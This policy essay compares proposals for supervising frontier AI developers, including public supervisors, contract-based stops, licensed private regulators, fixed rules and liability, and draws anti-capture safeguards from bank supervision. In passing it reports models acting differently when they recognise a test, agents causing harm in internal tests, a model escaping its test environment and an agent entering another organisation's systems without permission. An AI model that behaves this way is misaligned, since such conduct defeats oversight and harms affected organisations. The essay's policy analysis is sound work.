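The European Commission can order a model withdrawn from the EU market, but no American official has a standing right to examine a frontier developer and order changes. Researchers have proposed public supervisors, supervisors created by contract and licensed private regulators, while others prefer fixed rules or lawsuits. All of these approaches could fail, in different ways. Banking agencies have tried several safeguards against capture that an AI supervisor could copy.

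### Wills's case for a public supervisor

Wills would begin with a statute forbidding certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision. The developer would then report regularly on its work, safety measures and test results, and officials could ask for more information about anything that worried them. At first, officials might mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence.

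In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills doesn't recommend supervision for every industry, because officials can use their discretion arbitrarily. He sets three conditions for it: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal.

He thinks frontier AI meets them. Detailed rules would soon be outdated, and many of the worst risks are still speculative. A supervisor could watch for those risks without restricting developers much, then act if evidence of them appeared. It could also learn about unreleased models and how developers use them internally.

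The hardest condition to meet is that supervision could work, because the agency would have to hire people who understand frontier models. Wills accepts that governments often won't match industry salaries, but hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract good candidates. Dean Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, lends this some support by conceding that the British and American government institutes have by most accounts hired capable staff. But those institutes mostly test models by agreement with developers, and their staff have not had to overrule a developer when a delay would cost it billions.

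### Continuous supervision and its conditions

Bennett builds on Wills's work in an essay on what he calls "dedicated continuous supervision". Officials would specialise in one company and follow it throughout the year, with wide rights to information. Bennett finds the full version of this supervision only in finance and nuclear power. American nuclear inspectors have offices at the plants, but he expects AI supervisors could do most of their work elsewhere and visit to study material too sensitive to leave the building.

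He thinks this expensive arrangement makes sense when firms change quickly, are hard to understand and can game predictable requirements. There must also be few firms to supervise, and accidents must be very damaging.

Bennett is unsure what makes an industry prone to gaming, beyond the money at stake. AI has at least one additional problem because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. A developer that knows which test an official will run could therefore pass it without intending to deceive anyone. An official who can also read records of the model's ordinary work is harder to mislead.

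The complexity of AI is a reason both for and against supervision. A team that studies one developer for years will understand it better than a visiting auditor. Bennett also thinks the lack of agreed safety measurements favours flexible supervision over fixed rules. However, Kwak's theory of cultural capture predicts that supervisors will defer to industry most on questions that are complex and lack agreed measurements. Bennett would start by assessing a developer's process for managing risk and investigate further where necessary. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also concentrated on process, and gave too little attention to the risk itself.

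The argument based on speed is stronger. A supervisor who came only at release, or once a year, could have missed the harm that OpenAI's agents did during internal tests. But continuous supervision would help only if someone read the logs and understood them, which took OpenAI's own engineers about two months.

Bennett assumes that an AI accident could be at least roughly as costly as a banking or nuclear one, although no AI accident has yet been on that scale. But supervision would not have to prevent much harm to pay for itself. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank groups. Teams of that size at the three to six American companies Bennett counts at the frontier would need between 45 and 120 people in total. Their salaries would be trivial compared with the companies' revenues. Unnecessary delays could cost far more, however, and finding 120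 suitable people might be difficult.

The plan is affordable because there are few companies, but for the same reason one captured team could leave a large share of the industry unsupervised. The number of companies may grow because reproducing a given level of capability gets cheaper over time. Bennett suggests lighter supervision for some developers if that happens.

### Supervision by contract

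Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers to act before a statute is in place, first by publishing who can stop a training run or a release, then by signing a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop either. Legislation would follow.

Under the contract, a supervisory team would work inside each developer and be paid from a pooled fund. It would take a concern to a named executive, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a deadline at each step. The proposal lists three actions that one person on the team could block: starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting agents work outside an isolated test environment. The chief executive could not dismiss that person.

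Rosenbacke and colleagues take their precedent from nineteenth-century New York, where banks settled payments through a shared clearing house. Before there was statutory supervision, the clearing house examined members that were the subject of rumours, published its findings and could suspend or expel them.

Expulsion frightened banks because they needed the clearing house every day, but AI developers don't depend on one another in the same way. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a contract "binds least when it matters most". A developer facing a costly stop could withdraw, reorganise itself or move the work to another country. The researchers want the contract to set out the consequences in each case, and they want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to deal only with supervised developers.

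Cloud providers could put pressure on a developer that rents its computing power, but they would have much less influence over Google or xAI, which run their own data centres. Amazon both sells computing to Anthropic and owns part of it, so it might not want to enforce a stop. The contract would also need a remedy that works within hours, because damages awarded years later would not undo a release. Developers could agree in advance that a court may order them to stop, or deposit a large sum that they would lose if they refused to stop.

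Because no developer wants to be the only one bound by such a contract, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the power to stop training and releases should take effect only once a set number have signed. This would reduce the disadvantage of signing early, but a joint agreement to halt work might need protection from antitrust law.

To counter passive supervision, the proposal would require the supervisor to record its decisions not to act, and others would review them. The supervisor's rules would also state what evidence justifies a stop, how long the stop lasts and how the developer can appeal.

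The case for the independent body is less convincing. It would have five to seven members, and no contributor could supply more than 20 per cent of its funding. That requires at least five contributors, which is why the plan also includes contributions from large investors. The body would not inspect models, yet only it could extend an emergency stop. To decide whether to do so, it would have to hire technical advisers or trust the team that had requested the stop. The proposal discloses that three of its authors work on tools for this kind of decision review.

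### Licensed private regulators

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that one central agency would face pressure from the AI industry and also from lawyers, doctors, media companies and others whose work AI may replace. Those groups might ask it to require a licensed professional to check a model's work, even where the check did little for safety. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

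He also doubts that government would fund a capable agency. The bureau that enforces American export controls on AI chips has often had bipartisan support, but he says it lacked money and relied on outdated computer systems.

Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private regulators, and a developer could choose whether to join one. The regulator would set standards and audit the developer every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer under tort law to be compensated for harm that users caused by misusing its model. A developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose this protection.

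Ball anticipates that developers might look for the most lenient regulator. The commission could revoke the licence of any private regulator it found negligent, and all of that regulator's clients would lose their protection at once. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator known for tolerating careless developers.

This threat is less credible when there are very few developers. If half the frontier industry used one private regulator, revoking that regulator's licence would expose all those companies to lawsuits, including ones that had done nothing wrong. Officials might hesitate to do that, as they have hesitated to close banks. The plan avoids making a single agency the target of every lobby, but it lets developers choose and pay their own regulators, the arrangement that produced false pollution audits in Gujarat.

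The plan also would not cover harm caused by a model that escaped from its developer's own test environment. The developer would still be liable, so victims of an incident like the one in July could sue. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which promotes independent verification, when he published the proposal.

### Rules that leave less to judgement

The best argument for fixed rules is that officials cannot quietly waive them. A government that wants to drop a safeguard required by statute has to change the law in public, and cannot rely on the "stealth deregulation" that Tarullo describes. Fixed rules also protect developers from officials who dislike them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) warns that a powerful AI supervisor could spy on developers' capabilities under the pretext of safety or punish a company that had fallen out of political favour.

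Mehta proposes rules modelled on bank capital requirements. A bank must hold more capital against riskier assets, and a developer would have to apply stricter safeguards to riskier models used inside the company. One of his measures of risk is "effective compute-at-risk":

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. A model with a C of 100 units, an A of 0.8 and an R of 0.5 scores 40, the product of the three. If the developer persuades an assessor to lower A to 0.4, the score falls to 20, although the model is the same.

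Another measure counts the hours that experts spend attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Hours count for more when the experts are independent or have deeper access to the model. With equally independent testers, 1,000 hours with full access would count as 1,000, while the same hours through the public interface would count as 200. Mehta describes these weights as placeholders.

These formulas require officials to judge autonomy, reach and independence. Banks have exploited similar choices when using their own models to calculate how risky their assets are. International rules now stop a bank's own calculation from falling below 72.5 per cent of the result from a standard method. Mehta would similarly publish a standard score beside the developer's own. He acknowledges that his framework could appear as rigorous as banking rules but lack the conditions that make bank ratios useful.

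Fixed rules can also miss new developments. Ball points out that many thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would not have covered them. He prefers rules that apply to a whole company and all its models. Fixed rules probably work best for duties that are easy to check and stay useful as models change, such as keeping logs and reporting incidents.

### Leaving it to the courts

Liability avoids several routes to capture. A court has no continuing relationship with the company before it. Jurors don't expect to work for the company and won't spend years sharing an office with its staff. The prospect of paying for harm also gives a developer a reason to act on private knowledge that no supervisor could match, and judges can develop the law from actual injuries.

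Ball raises practical objections to relying on liability lawsuits. Most cases end in dismissal or a settlement, so they produce no public findings or precedents. Only about half the compensation reaches victims, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and others struggling to buy insurance. Victims also have a reason to sue the richest company involved, even if another was more to blame.

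His broader objection is that AI will support almost every activity, as electricity and telephones do, and a telephone company doesn't compensate people whom its customers defraud. The comparison is imperfect because a developer that runs its own model can screen requests and refuse dangerous ones, whereas telephone companies don't normally listen to calls.

A victim also has to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face at first did not. A supervisor with access to developers' logs could help victims trace such an attack, so liability would probably work better alongside supervision than instead of it.

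### Safeguards against capture

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied how the OCC guards against capture by the largest banks. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) describes policies that make capturing a supervisor less valuable and others that limit the inducements banks can offer. According to GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019), the OCC already had some of these policies. It moved the lead examiner of each large bank to a different bank every five years and had other staff review findings before the bank received them. GAO still made nine recommendations.

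Evidence for the safeguards varies, and some would be hard to use in an industry with few firms and few experts.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it reduces leniency | Main difficulty in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating examiners | Indirect | Expertise is scarce and goes out of date |
| Cooling-off periods | Weak, and some points the other way | Few alternative employers |
| Comparing firms on one issue | Examples from banking | Few firms to compare |
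| Overlapping agencies | Natural experiments | Too few experts to staff several agencies |
| Outside review of the supervisor | It finds gaps; effect on leniency unclear | Reviewers need access to secrets |
| Formal dissenter | Reasoning only | None specific to AI |
| Seat for public-interest groups | Reasoning only | Few groups are both expert and independent |
| Protected whistleblowing | Mainly reasoning and individual cases | Few people know any one secret |
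| Automatic triggers | Mixed results in banking | No agreed measure of danger |

#### Rotation and cooling-off periods

A new lead examiner has no friendships at the bank and no past judgement of it to defend. The study of alternating state and federal examiners suggests that a different examiner can reach a different conclusion, but it compared examiners from different agencies rather than colleagues within one agency. In Gujarat, when plants chose and paid their own auditors, a three-year limit on auditing the same plant did not prevent false reports.

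Rotation also means losing supervisors' knowledge of a firm. Silicon Valley Bank's move from one supervisory team to another went badly, and a supervisor new to an AI developer would have to learn unfamiliar systems that might change within months. Five years between rotations is a long time in AI, but rotating more frequently would more often send supervisors who know one developer's secrets to oversee its competitors.

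An agency can also reduce social contact by moving examiners out of the firm's offices. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* reported that the OCC planned to do this at large banks until Comptroller Joseph Otting cancelled the plan. Examiners who work elsewhere would make fewer friends at the bank, but also have fewer informal conversations in which somebody might mention a problem.

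A cooling-off period bars officials from working for a firm they supervised for a set time after they leave government. It is meant to weaken any unspoken exchange of leniency for employment. American law already bars a bank's senior examiners from working for that bank for one year after they leave. However, the states that lost more examiners to finance supervised more strictly, so a long ban could deter good recruits without removing much leniency. A researcher might never join the agency if no frontier developer could hire them for several years after they left.

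One safeguard against capture is to recheck the work of officials who leave for firms they supervised. Reg Report's *Report outlines risks of 'regulatory capture'* (2020) reports GAO's finding that the FDIC had no process for collecting information about departing employees' future jobs. Without that information, the FDIC could not easily tell whose work to recheck. A supervisor of AI developers could require departing staff to disclose their next employer.

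#### Comparing firms and overlapping agencies

In a horizontal review, an examiner who has accepted a developer's weak security may reconsider after seeing what its competitors do. Comparison alone is not enough, since Silicon Valley Bank stood out from similar banks and its supervisors still acted too slowly. Officials reviewing AI developers would also have only a few companies to compare, and those companies could all overlook the same risks.

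Such reviews could still find dangers that no developer can see alone. Mehta suggests checking whether the same method defeats safeguards at two or more developers, or whether several developers cross a danger threshold at about the same time. The reviewers would need strict rules against sharing one developer's methods with another.

Overlapping agencies make capture harder because a firm has to influence all of them. This safeguard has the best evidence, which comes from the study of alternating state and federal examiners. The study also found that supervision became more lenient when the stricter agency examined banks less often, so the stricter agency has to keep examining the firm. The firm also can't be allowed to choose between the agencies, which is what Countrywide did.

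AI developers that operate internationally already deal with several governments, but many of those governments' tests are voluntary. A second American supervisor would compete with the first for experts. It might do more good by repeating a sample of the first agency's most important work than by duplicating all of it.

#### Reviewing the supervisor

GAO found that the OCC had no policy of checking data that might reveal conflicts of interest when it chose an examination team. American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture* also quotes GAO's finding that examiners had to delete drafts of key documents. An outside reviewer therefore could not see whether an examiner had made a serious criticism that a superior later softened. Tarullo found the same gap in the public reports on the 2023 bank failures.

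GAO wanted examiners to keep such drafts and to document the discussions behind important decisions. According to Native Finance's *Government Report*, the OCC objected that early drafts might not contain fully informed conclusions and that extra material would make useful information harder to find. Examiners might also write less candidly if they expected outsiders to read every draft. An AI supervisor could limit this risk by keeping only the original finding, the final version and the reason for any important change.

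Weak records do not show that examiners were captured, and GAO did not establish that better records make examiners stricter. But outside review has a clear advantage over a supervisor's assessment of itself, which can be too favorable. The Federal Reserve's own staff continued to praise the San Francisco supervisors until shortly before Silicon Valley Bank failed.

Outside review should also look for abuse of power. Mehta proposes limits on how the government may use developers' reports, a right to challenge important decisions in court, and supervisory powers that expire unless the legislature renews them.

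#### Dissenters, public-interest groups and whistleblowers

An agency could require one official to argue against every decision to leave a developer alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Catholic Church, which for about four centuries paid an official to oppose each candidate for sainthood. The Church weakened the office in 1983, and the number of new saints then rose sharply. Other changes may explain the rise, and a higher number doesn't prove that the new saints were less deserving. The paper treats its historical examples as illustrations rather than evidence.

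A dissenter would cost little, but coworkers might start to ignore someone whose job is always to object. Rosenbacke and colleagues would reduce this risk by requiring managers to answer a warning in writing before they go ahead.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more ambitious safeguard in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They would give a public-interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with the firm and the same right to take the firm to court. A firm would then have to win over both the regulator and the group. Other groups could compete for the position, so a captured group could lose it. Their case for this rests on reasoning, including simple game theory, and assumes that the group represents the public better than the regulator does.

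In AI, many groups with enough expertise depend on developers for access or on donors with their own interests. Developers would also object strongly to sharing secrets with these groups. A group could instead have the right to see the supervisor's main findings and demand reasons for inaction, without access to the models.

Protecting whistleblowers helps a supervisor get information that the firm's managers might withhold, and makes it harder for a captured official to claim ignorance. The disputed dismissals at OpenAI show why staff at AI developers might want the kind of protection that bank employees have. That protection would have to cover more than breaches of the law, because many dangerous decisions at an AI developer may be legal. A whistleblower's identity is harder to keep secret when only a handful of people know about a training run. The supervisor would also have to investigate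 complaints that turn out to be false or mistaken.

#### Automatic triggers

Before the 2007–2009 crisis, supervisors found risks at large banks but did not always act on them, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2019). An automatic trigger gives supervisors less freedom to delay. The main American example is prompt corrective action, which Congress created in 1991. A bank whose capital falls below the minimum must restrict its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. If its tangible equity falls to 2 per cent or less of its assets, the authorities must normally close it or take control within 90 days.

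These automatic measures depend on the capital that banks report, so most failing banks escaped them, and Silicon Valley Bank never triggered them. Automatic triggers therefore work only if examiners can make firms report problems accurately.

AI developers have no equivalent of a capital ratio. Mehta proposes tying safeguards partly to measures averaged over recent weeks or months, and tightening them immediately if a model crosses a danger threshold announced in advance. He expects some developers to hide progress or race to cross a threshold before stricter rules apply, so he would add strong audit powers and penalties for false reports.

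Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long they took to build each generation of a model and how long an independent team needed to check it. Each developer would also state in advance which checks must be complete before its next major step. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't claim that a model is safe if checking keeps pace with building, since a long review can still miss problems.

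A trigger based on an event might be easier to apply than one based on a danger score. For example, if a developer's agent entered another organisation's systems without permission, the developer might have to suspend similar work until an outsider had checked the correction. This could stop some harmless work, but officials would not have to decide during a crisis whether the developer could tolerate the delay. Somebody would still have to notice the event and recognise its importance, which OpenAI's engineers did not do at first.
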